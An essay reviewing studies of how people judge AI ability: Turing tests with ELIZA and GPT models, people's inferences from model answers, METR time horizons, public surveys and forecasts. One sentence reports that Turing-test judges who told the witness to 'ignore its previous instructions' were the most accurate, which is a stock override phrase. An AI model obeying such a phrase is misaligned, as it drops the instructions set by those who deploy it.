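Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran three studies in which some judges talked to ELIZA without knowing it. A program can do well in a Turing test because it imitates people skillfully or because the judges are credulous. Jones and Bergen reasoned that skill could not explain ELIZA's score, so the score would show how credulous the judges were.

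In the first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media to play a game on a public website. A judge exchanged short messages with one unseen partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether it was a person or an AI. Jones and Bergen analyzed 4,730 games. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 6 to 50 percent of games, depending on its instructions. The most successful instructions told it to be young, sassy and brief, to type mostly in lowercase and to be bad at math. ELIZA fooled judges in 22 percent of games, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3.5 with its best instructions.

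Jones and Bergen offered several explanations for ELIZA's score. It had none of the habits by which people recognize language models, such as wordiness and eagerness to help. It also made no factual errors, because it asserted almost nothing. And some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. They assumed that any AI in 2023 would do better, so they concluded that only an uncooperative person would write such poor replies. These judges were not under the ELIZA effect, since they recognized that the replies were poor.

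Counting only each judge's first game reverses ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5. ELIZA's rate falls to 15 percent, and that of the best GPT-3.5 version rises to 26 percent. These figures come from just 39 ELIZA games and 19 GPT-3.5 games, and the rates would have been practically equal if two of the GPT-3.5 judges had decided differently. ELIZA's rate in later games works out to about 24 percent. Judges who had met a few language models may have learned what an AI usually sounds like and then judged ELIZA human because it sounded different. But with so few first games, the rise from 15 to 24 percent could easily be chance.

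The second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, was a better test. Jones and Bergen (2024) registered their hypotheses in advance, paid 500 people to play one game each, and assigned their roles at random. ELIZA again fooled judges in 22 percent of games, but GPT-3.5 now did so in 50 percent, close to GPT-4's 54. GPT-3.5 had new instructions, adapted from the best ones for GPT-4. With the earlier version of those instructions, it had fooled judges in only 14 percent of 28 games. The judges and the version of GPT-3.5 had changed too, so it isn't clear what made the difference. But the 2023 result was not good evidence that GPT-3.5 was no better than ELIZA, even at seeming human.

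In both studies, judges mistook about a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen expected this to happen as AI improved. A sensible reply is enough to identify a person when every program is as clumsy as ELIZA, but not once people believe that an AI can reply sensibly.

For the third study, Jones and Bergen used Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person. The machine wins if the judge picks it, which would happen half the time if judges guessed. The results circulated in 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026, with a further experiment, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Students and paid online participants played 1,023 five-minute games. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games when its instructions told it to act as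 an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, but only 36 percent without that persona. ELIZA won 23 percent, and GPT-4o, which had no persona, won 21 percent.

The added experiment tripled the time limit to 15 minutes and involved 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it and won 59 percent of its games. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges took each partner for a person.

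| Partner | First study | Second study | Third study, 5 minutes | Third study, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22 | 22 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, best instructions | 20 | 50 | – | – |
| GPT-4, best instructions | 50 | 54 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | – | – | 21 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | – | – | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | – | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |

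Judges took ELIZA for a human about as often in each study, while the rates for language models changed a great deal. This suggests that judges did not simply become more or less gullible between studies. But the rate is a poor measure of ability, since GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA even though it could write programs and explain calculus and ELIZA could only rearrange the user's sentences. Judges rejected GPT-4o because they recognized it as a language model, and ELIZA mostly because its replies made no sense.

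### Two opposite errors in one experiment

Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each partner with their ideas of how people behave and how AI behaves. Many of those who picked ELIZA over a real person as the human said it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

That can be good reasoning from a false assumption. Suppose a judge in a two-way game thinks that people are rude in 20 percent of such chats and AI programs in 2 percent, and that a person and a program are equally likely to be on the other end. If the partner is rude, the chance that it is a person is

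0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose that half of the programs in the experiment are ELIZA, which comes across as rude in 40 percent of chats. The average for programs is then 21 percent, and the chance falls to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.21) ≈ 49%.

Rude replies no longer help distinguish people from chatbots. The judge's only mistake was failing to consider that a study of modern AI might include a program from the 1960s.

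The same expectation leads to the opposite error with GPT-4.5. A judge who believes that AI is always polite, correct and well informed will decide that a witness who is vague and uses slang is a person, because the judge underestimates the model's ability to play a part. The belief that AI sounds like a helpful assistant can therefore make people mistake both ELIZA and GPT-4.5 for humans, ELIZA because it is worse than they expect an AI to be and GPT-4.5 because it can hide its abilities. The belief still has some basis, since judges who chose a witness because it didn't know something "that any AI should know" were right more often than most.

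ELIZA's 23 percent win rate doesn't measure the size of the ELIZA effect, because judges chose it for different reasons. Some probably found it understanding, but others chose it because it was rude, and some may not have been paying attention. If 46 percent of the judges had guessed at random and the rest had always been right, ELIZA's win rate would also have been 23 percent. Inattention can't explain GPT-4.5's 73 percent, because random guessing moves the rate toward 50 percent, not above it.

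A skeptic could object that GPT-4.5 used the same ruse as Eugene Goostman, whose persona's youth and poor English excused its ignorance. Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered a great deal, but they point out that in a three-way game the machine has to seem more human than a real person whom the judge is questioning at the same time. But nobody coached the human witnesses, and they suggest that people told to play an introverted 19-year-old might have done as well as the model. Bergen added, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

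Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, which also made the task easier for the machines. Those who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate, though this may be because judges who think of such tricks are better at the game in general. Weintraub had recommended using gibberish against his own program in 1991.

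Experience with chatbots made little difference. In the first study, people who said they knew something about language models were better judges than those who knew nothing, but neither later study confirmed this. How often someone used chatbots did not reliably predict accuracy in any of the three. If familiarity with chatbots distorts people's idea of AI, these studies did not show that it leads to more wrong verdicts. But the question was how often people used chatbots, and people learn different things from an hour a day with GPT-4 than from an hour a day with Alexa.

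### From one answer to the next

Unlike a Turing test judge, a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine has to decide what to trust it with. Nobody can try every task, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question revises their belief about how it will answer another.

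Let *f* be the model, *x* the question the person cares about, and *x′* the question the person has seen it answer. Vafa and colleagues write *b*(*x* | *f*) for the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get *x* right, and *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) for the same belief after seeing the answer to *x′*. The change in belief is

Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*).

If someone gives a model a 40 percent chance of solving a calculus problem *x*, then raises that to 90 percent after watching it solve another one, the change is 0.5. The formula doesn't measure whether the change was wise, which depends on how the model then does on *x*.

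Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second is at least as good on every question. Each model has one user, who has 100 questions of each of the three types. The first model's user sees that it can do only arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model's user sees it handle multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so its accuracy in use is 67 percent, compared with 100 percent for the weaker model.

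Which user does better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts *c* points. The first user scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100*c*, so the second does better if *c* is below 1, despite misjudging the model. If *c* is 5, the second user scores −300. With an accurate idea of the model, that user would have skipped single-variable calculus and scored 200. The loss comes entirely from the user assuming that a program able to do the harder thing can do the easier one. That assumption is usually safe for people but often isn't for language models, because their abilities are much less even.

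Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out what people infer from a model's answers. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The team collected 18,972 such judgments.

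In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. This seems sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of responses that showed no change, the team trained the language model BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, then mostly used those. The collection therefore contains many more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

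BERT could predict from the text of the questions whether people would change their minds, and it did so better than simple rules, so the changes were not just noise. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46 percent if the first answer was wrong and 32 percent if it was right. Someone who has seen an old chatbot fail might likewise remember the failure as more telling than its successes. This needn't be a bias, because failures are often better evidence than successes. If a model fails an easy question about colors, it probably can't do hard chemistry, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that it can.

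Some of the inferences were badly wrong. Respondents who saw Llama-2 70B, the largest of Meta's Llama-2 models, work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a simple arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The model also tracked three soccer players as they traded positions, but then failed an almost identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs matched what each model got right. For a single question, let *y* be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will be right. The score is

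*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

Confidence in a right answer earns up to 1 point, and doubt about a wrong one earns up to α points. Someone who weighs outcomes this way should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. The team then divided each model's total by its highest possible total.

GPT-4 scored 0.569 with a threshold of 50 percent, the best of the eight models, but 0.379 with a threshold of 99 percent, the worst. The best at 99 percent was Alpaca 7B, a small and much weaker model, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and do worse where mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 gets the first question right more often, which raises people's confidence in its next answer, including when that answer is wrong.

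The reversal is small and appears only at the strictest thresholds. At 90 percent, GPT-4 was still ahead. At 99 percent, almost the whole score depends on how much people doubted each model's wrong answers, and on average they gave those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, which gives GPT-4 no credit for making fewer mistakes. A hospital choosing between the two would care about how many wrong answers it acted on, and that number could easily be lower with GPT-4.

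The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's predictions of what people would think, and nobody in the survey gave a model a task. The models are also old. Today's frontier models get most of these benchmark questions right, so people who assume that a model that answers one question can answer another would be right far more often now. Vafa and colleagues expected the way people make these inferences to change too, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

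### Which chatbot people had in mind

In Vafa and colleagues' formula, a memory of an old chatbot would affect the starting belief *b*(*x* | *f*), which the respondent holds before seeing any answer. A person who pictures a bank's scripted chatbot might start at 20 percent, and one who pictures GPT-4 might start at 80. The survey did not name a model, so respondents had to imagine one, and nobody recorded which. Low starting beliefs could come from anchoring, an outdated impression of ChatGPT, or a correct belief that the question was hard.

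Colombatto and colleagues asked people how often they used assistants such as Siri and Alexa and, separately, how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers could use the answers to check whether heavy users of the older assistants rate ChatGPT's intelligence lower. Even if heavy users do give lower ratings, they may differ from other people in age, income or interest in technology, and any of these could explain the result.

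The third Turing test study came closest to the right comparison, though it was designed for another purpose. Each judge played five-minute games with one partner from each of four groups, and in one group the partner was randomly assigned to be ELIZA or GPT-4o. The transcripts are public, so anyone could compare how judges treated GPT-4.5 after meeting one or the other. But Jones and Bergen never told judges whether they had been right, so a judge who mistook ELIZA for a rude stranger would have formed no impression of an old chatbot. The study also asked judges to decide who was human, not to assess what a program could do.

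A direct test, which none of these studies ran, could combine the two methods. Researchers would randomly assign people to spend ten minutes with ELIZA, an early language model or no chatbot, and tell them what they were using. Everyone would then see a current model answer the same few questions and estimate its chances of answering others correctly, for which the researchers would already have its results.

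## Old and free models as the public's point of reference, 2023 to 2026

Many people's idea of a language model comes from the free one, or from the one already built into an app they use. In December 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people work with AI, reported that almost everyone at his talks raised a hand when he asked who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked about GPT-4. GPT-4 had come out nine months earlier, and ChatGPT users had to pay for it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Mollick concluded that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI was "causing people to miss why AI seems like such a huge deal" to the few who used advanced systems.

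Caplan gave the original ChatGPT a D on an economics exam, and GPT-4 later earned an A on the same exam, so someone who knew only the free version could badly underrate the best AI of the time. Mollick's audiences were probably more interested in AI than most people, which suggests that even fewer of the general public had used GPT-4. But a show of hands about who had used GPT-4 doesn't measure what people thought of AI. People who already think highly of AI are also more likely to pay for it, which is an alternative to Mollick's explanation.

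### Old models in current products

OpenAI narrowed that gap in May 2024, when it gave free users limited access to a newer model, GPT-4o. Two years later GPT-4o was old, but people were still talking to a similar model. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode, which holds spoken conversations, ran on "a much older, much weaker model" than the rest of the product. When users asked for the end date of its training data, the answer was April 2024. Models can be wrong about their own training, but Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also described voice mode as behind the rest of the product in a post that Willison quoted. Willison thought this would surprise many people, because it feels as if the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one.

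Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. They pay for the computing power behind every answer, and free users pay nothing. A spoken conversation also leaves a model little time to work through a problem before it replies. Karpathy suspected neglect too, calling voice mode "slightly orphaned (?)".

A person can use the free version of ChatGPT every day and still have an outdated impression of what ChatGPT can do. Someone who used it yesterday may reasonably believe their impression is current, but a subscriber may be using a model two years newer under the same name. Asking people when they last used a chatbot would not reveal this difference.

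Other people know a chatbot's mistakes only from short videos online. Karpathy wrote that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions in your Instagram's reels". Suppose a voice assistant gets 999 of every 1,000 easy questions right. If a million people each ask it one question, it makes 1,000 mistakes, and people will share the funniest. Someone who watches five of these clips learns that such mistakes happen, but not how often, and usually not which model made them. In their work on the human generalization function, Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones, which suggests that the clips could have a large effect. Karpathy did not measure how many people had formed their opinions this way.

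### Two groups of users, and two differences between them

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes Karpathy's post on why people disagree so sharply over AI. One group had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and based their opinion on its silly mistakes and invented facts. The other group used the newest models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. They ran the models inside coding tools, where the models could work for an hour without help and reorganize an entire code base. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

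Karpathy thought it also mattered that the groups used AI for different things, because models had improved most at technical work. He said reinforcement learning works well on technical tasks because a program can check the answers, while essays are harder to grade. He added that businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies assign more of their staff to improving it.

Someone who uses AI to write wedding speeches and plan vacations might switch to the best model available and find it only a little better. Their low opinion of AI would be correct for those tasks, but they would be wrong to conclude that it can't reorganize a code base. A programmer can make the opposite error by assuming a model that has transformed programming must have improved just as much at writing speeches.

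The Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, drew a similar contrast between an average manager and a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches the models improve all day and is sometimes frightened by them. Both are imaginary, so they are not evidence of how many people think this way. But VandeHei and Allen also note that people inside the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so even a paying subscriber is slightly out of date by comparison.

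Karpathy's two groups differed in both the models they used and the work they did, so comparing them can't separate his two explanations. An experiment could do so by giving casual users the best current model for the tasks they already use AI for. A sharp rise in their opinion of AI would mean that the old model had caused their low opinion, while little change would mean that they had been right about their own tasks.

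### How far out of date a year-old impression is

For some technical tasks, researchers can estimate how quickly an impression of a model becomes outdated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described one method in March 2025. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

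Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that multiplies them by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

On METR's tasks, then, someone who still pictures the best model of a year ago underestimates today's best by a factor of about ten. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, also put recent growth at about tenfold a year, but estimated only about threefold a year before 2024, so impressions went out of date more slowly then.

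Real models don't follow the trend exactly. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. A tenfold increase would be about 48 hours, but in November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, between five and six times as long. METR measured the later figure on new, harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

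The figure for any one model is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would take. The rate of growth is more reliable. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong writer, reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is off by 10 percent, a year's growth is between eightfold and thirteenfold.

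Many users would hardly notice a tenfold increase in a model's time horizon. METR fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple curve of this kind, the odds of success equal the model's time horizon divided by the length of the task. The table uses this formula to compare models with 5-hour and 50-hour horizons.

| Length of task | Chance of success, 5-hour horizon | Chance of success, 50-hour horizon |
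|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 hours | 33% | 83% |

Someone who gives the older model two 10-minute tasks a week sees it fail once every three or four months. The newer model fails far less often, but this person could easily use it for a year without noticing the difference. Someone who gives the models 10-hour tasks sees the older one fail most of the time and the newer one succeed most of the time. Both people could describe their experience honestly and still disagree about whether AI had changed much that year.

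The percentages are only illustrative, since the real curve may be steeper or flatter. METR (2026) warned in a January note that its curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easiest and hardest tasks separately, so it is less reliable for tasks that a model nearly always completes. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

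### Work that METR's tasks leave out

METR never presented the time horizon as a measure of all work. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it wrote that models still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Most of the tasks had answers that a computer could check, but a program can pass every test and still be hard for someone else to change. METR says in its question-and-answer page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole.

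The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so old impressions of how well models do this kind of work can also go out of date, though nobody can say by how much.

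One explanation for the fast growth on METR's tasks, put forward in *How to game the METR plot*, is that companies train their models for this kind of work. Most of the tasks in the range that mattered when the post appeared involved cybersecurity or training machine learning models, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting these skills. That range also had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. The post argues, without accusing the companies of cheating, that the growth may not extend to work they aren't concentrating on, which is close to Karpathy's second explanation.

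Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He looked at the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

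Naam's comparison extrapolated from a general index of model ability to estimate how each model would have done on METR's tasks, instead of using METR's own measurements, and this may have introduced errors. Some of the jobs that staff gave the models may also have been impossible for anyone. Naam answers both objections in his article. A 33-fold gap seems too large for these problems to explain completely. If he is right about the slower growth, a year-old impression of how well models do ordinary office work is probably off by much less than a factor of ten.

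### What people think happens inside a chatbot

Most people have never heard of time horizons, and surveys show that many are also unsure what kind of program a chatbot is. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and weighted the results to represent the country. The education researcher Punya Mishra analyzed the public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). One question was what an AI is actually doing when it answers a prompt.

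| Answer chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

The script is a good description of ELIZA or a bank's old chatbot, but the fifth of Americans who chose it did not necessarily have such a program in mind. Some of them were probably guessing. If the 6 percent who chose a hidden human writer were all guessing, and people who guess choose evenly among the four answers, then 24 percent of respondents were guessing. Subtracting 6 points of guesses from the script's share leaves about 15 percent who believed in the script. Even those people may never have used a scripted chatbot. In the same survey, 42 percent had never used any AI chatbot, and someone who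 knows only that programmers write programs might suppose that they write the replies too.

On a separate question, a third of the sample answered that programmers had written rules telling the AI how to write, and older respondents were more likely to believe this. Anchoring could explain the age difference, because older people have known rule-following computers for longer. But frequent users and college graduates were more likely to answer correctly that AI learns from huge amounts of text, so older respondents may instead have had less information about AI.

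People did not learn what a chatbot does when it answers by using one. Among regular users, 27 percent chose word prediction and 44 percent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that AI makes things up (49 percent versus 52 percent, a difference small enough to be chance).

Mishra worries that people who mistakenly picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much, because they think somebody has verified its answers. The same belief can also lead people to expect too little. A database can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so a person who pictures one has no reason to expect a new proof or a working program for an unusual purpose.

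The database answer was also less wrong in 2025 than it would have been in 2022. By then several popular chatbots could search the web and write an answer from what they found, and respondents who had seen links below an answer had some reason to think the chatbot had looked something up. Knowing the correct answer doesn't guarantee realistic expectations either. Some critics who knew that language models predict words concluded that the models would never learn to add. The survey measured what people know about how chatbots work. Someone can be wrong about that and still have a good idea of what chatbots can do for them, as many people do with cars.

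### What comes to mind, and who has tried it

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, representative of the United States, from February 17 to 23, 2026. Pew asked, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" and let people answer in their own words. About three in ten mentioned chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*, and 7 percent mentioned images and videos.

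Chatbots were by far the most common answer, so it is plausible that people judge AI partly by the chatbots they know. But most respondents gave other answers, and someone who thinks first of *The Terminator* is unlikely to underestimate AI because they remember ELIZA. The category also combines people who said "chatbots" with people who named a product, so it doesn't show whether they were picturing the free ChatGPT of 2023, a shop's customer service assistant or a model from that month.

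Fifty-one percent of respondents said they did not use AI chatbots, and only 18 percent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. Yet 87 percent had heard at least a little about chatbots, up from 72 percent in August 2024, and the share who had heard a lot rose from 28 to 44 percent. Many Americans must therefore base their opinions of chatbots on what others tell them, or on having tried one and given up. The 51 percent includes both people who never used a chatbot and people who stopped, and only those who stopped can have an outdated impression from their own use.

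A poll by Elon University found much wider use. In May 2026, 65 percent of American adults said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Growth can't easily explain the gap with Pew's figure, because Pew's survey was just three months earlier and Elon's own figure had risen by only 13 points in more than a year. The two organizations probably recruited different kinds of people or asked the question differently. The share of the country with no current experience of chatbots was half in early 2026 by Pew's figure, and at most about a third a few months later by Elon's.

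Rainie and Anderson write that most users reported generally positive experiences, such as learning new things or getting better advice than family or friends might have given. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the public dismisses AI because the free version is bad, although people can be happy with a chatbot that helps with a letter and not know that a better one could write software.

### Agreement about the present and disagreement about 2030

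If people underrate AI because they remember old chatbots, they should rate it lower than people who use the newest models every day. Anthropic tested something close to this in August 2026, when it asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the method in more detail. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

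Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they disagreed about the future. 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. This counts against the simple explanation that the public has a low opinion of AI because it is thinking of an old chatbot. If that were the reason, the public should also have rated present models lower than staff did.

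Still, the agreement may have been weaker among people with little experience of AI. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis. The people who gave them may well have had the vaguest or oldest impressions. Respondents had also signed up for an online panel, which excludes adults who don't use the internet, and weighting by age, education and income can't fully correct for that.

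A different kind of anchoring could explain the disagreement about 2030. Members of the public judge what AI can do today much as the staff do. They may start their forecasts from that judgment, rather than from a chatbot they remember, and then allow too little for further progress.

The staff also have information that the public lacks, including experience of models the company hasn't released. Among staff, 59 percent said that AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. So the groups can agree that AI can write a good program but have very different experiences of how much that helps. Anthropic fed each person's answers into an economic model. The answers of the typical member of the public implied growth of 5.4 percent in the American economy in 2030, compared with 17.1 percent for the typical employee. According to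 Park, beliefs about time saved contributed most to this difference.

Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the groups' jobs. Over half of the Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5 percent of American workers. Many Anthropic employees write software, while many other Americans lift patients, repair pipes or look after children, so both groups could be right about their own work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups probably differ in their experiences of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the job market.

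Staff at AI companies are not a neutral standard either. People who expect AI to achieve great things are more likely to join, and they may gain financially if it does.

When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the survey questions soon afterward, with 7,613 adults from September 17 to 24, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Chance is unlikely to produce a rise that large in samples of this size, and the rise seems too fast for many people to have replaced an old chatbot with a new one. The news is a more likely cause. About ten days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a post warning that AI could end humanity, which VandeHei and Allen report was viewed 142 million times. Someone who read it might have come to expect more of AI without trying a better model.

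Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives the first results of a survey of Claude users that began in April. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* quotes the company's finding that expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" across groups, regardless of experience. Experienced users should have expected slower progress than new users if long experience of older models held expectations down. But everyone surveyed had chosen to use Claude, so the survey is weak evidence about people who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and never went back.

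### Comparing users with non-users

Cross-sectional surveys like these compare different people at one time, so they can show that users and non-users have different opinions, but not that using AI changed anyone's mind. People with a low opinion of chatbots may avoid them, or they may have a low opinion because they haven't tried a good one. Their jobs may also affect both how much they use AI and what they think of it.

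A made-up example shows how large a difference jobs alone could produce. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people do technical work. They rate AI's ability at 80 out of 100, and 70 percent of them use it. The other 600 rate it at 40, and 30 percent of them use it. There are then 280 technical and 180 other users, whose average rating is

(280 × 80 + 180 × 40) / 460 ≈ 64.

The 120 technical and 420 other non-users have an average rating of

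(120 × 80 + 420 × 40) / 540 ≈ 49.

In this example, users rate AI 15 points higher than non-users, although nobody changed their rating after using it. Anyone reading a survey that compared only these two groups could easily mistake the difference for an effect of experience. Surveys of worry about AI have the same problem. In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, people who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss, but Anthropic acknowledged that this difference could have many explanations.

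The figures in these surveys also don't separate people by the model they had used. Someone who had used free ChatGPT once in 2023 and someone who had used voice mode on the morning of the survey could both count as having experience of AI, and neither would know what a current frontier model can do. Pollsters could ask which product people had used, when they had used it, and whether they had paid for it. Many respondents wouldn't know which model had answered them, but they could usually say whether they had typed or spoken.

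Repeating a survey helps only partly, because a change in the overall share doesn't show which individuals changed or why. Pew found, for example, that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026. Its respondents belong to a standing panel, so Pew could question the same people before and after they switched to a newer model. Even then, people who choose to switch may already have been growing more impressed with AI. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign who gets the newer model first.

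## Forecasts of AI progress and the pull of current performance, 2021 to 2026

A forecast can be easier to check than an opinion about what AI can do now, because it has a date after which anyone can compare it with the result. Forecasts of benchmark scores are also unusually well suited to studying anchoring, because the forecaster usually knows the current score, which is on the same scale as the forecast. Forecasters who rely too heavily on what models can do today should repeatedly predict scores that are too low.

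### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best scores any program would have reached on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

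Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, reviewed the results in 2023. The best model in 2021 had solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best model by then reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected the top score to rise from 44 percent to 57 percent, and it reached 68 percent. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did.

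The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on the closing date. The 50.3 percent result came out on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. On the two benchmarks that did not involve language, the forecasts were somewhat too low for recognizing actions in videos and somewhat too high for recognizing images altered to fool the program.

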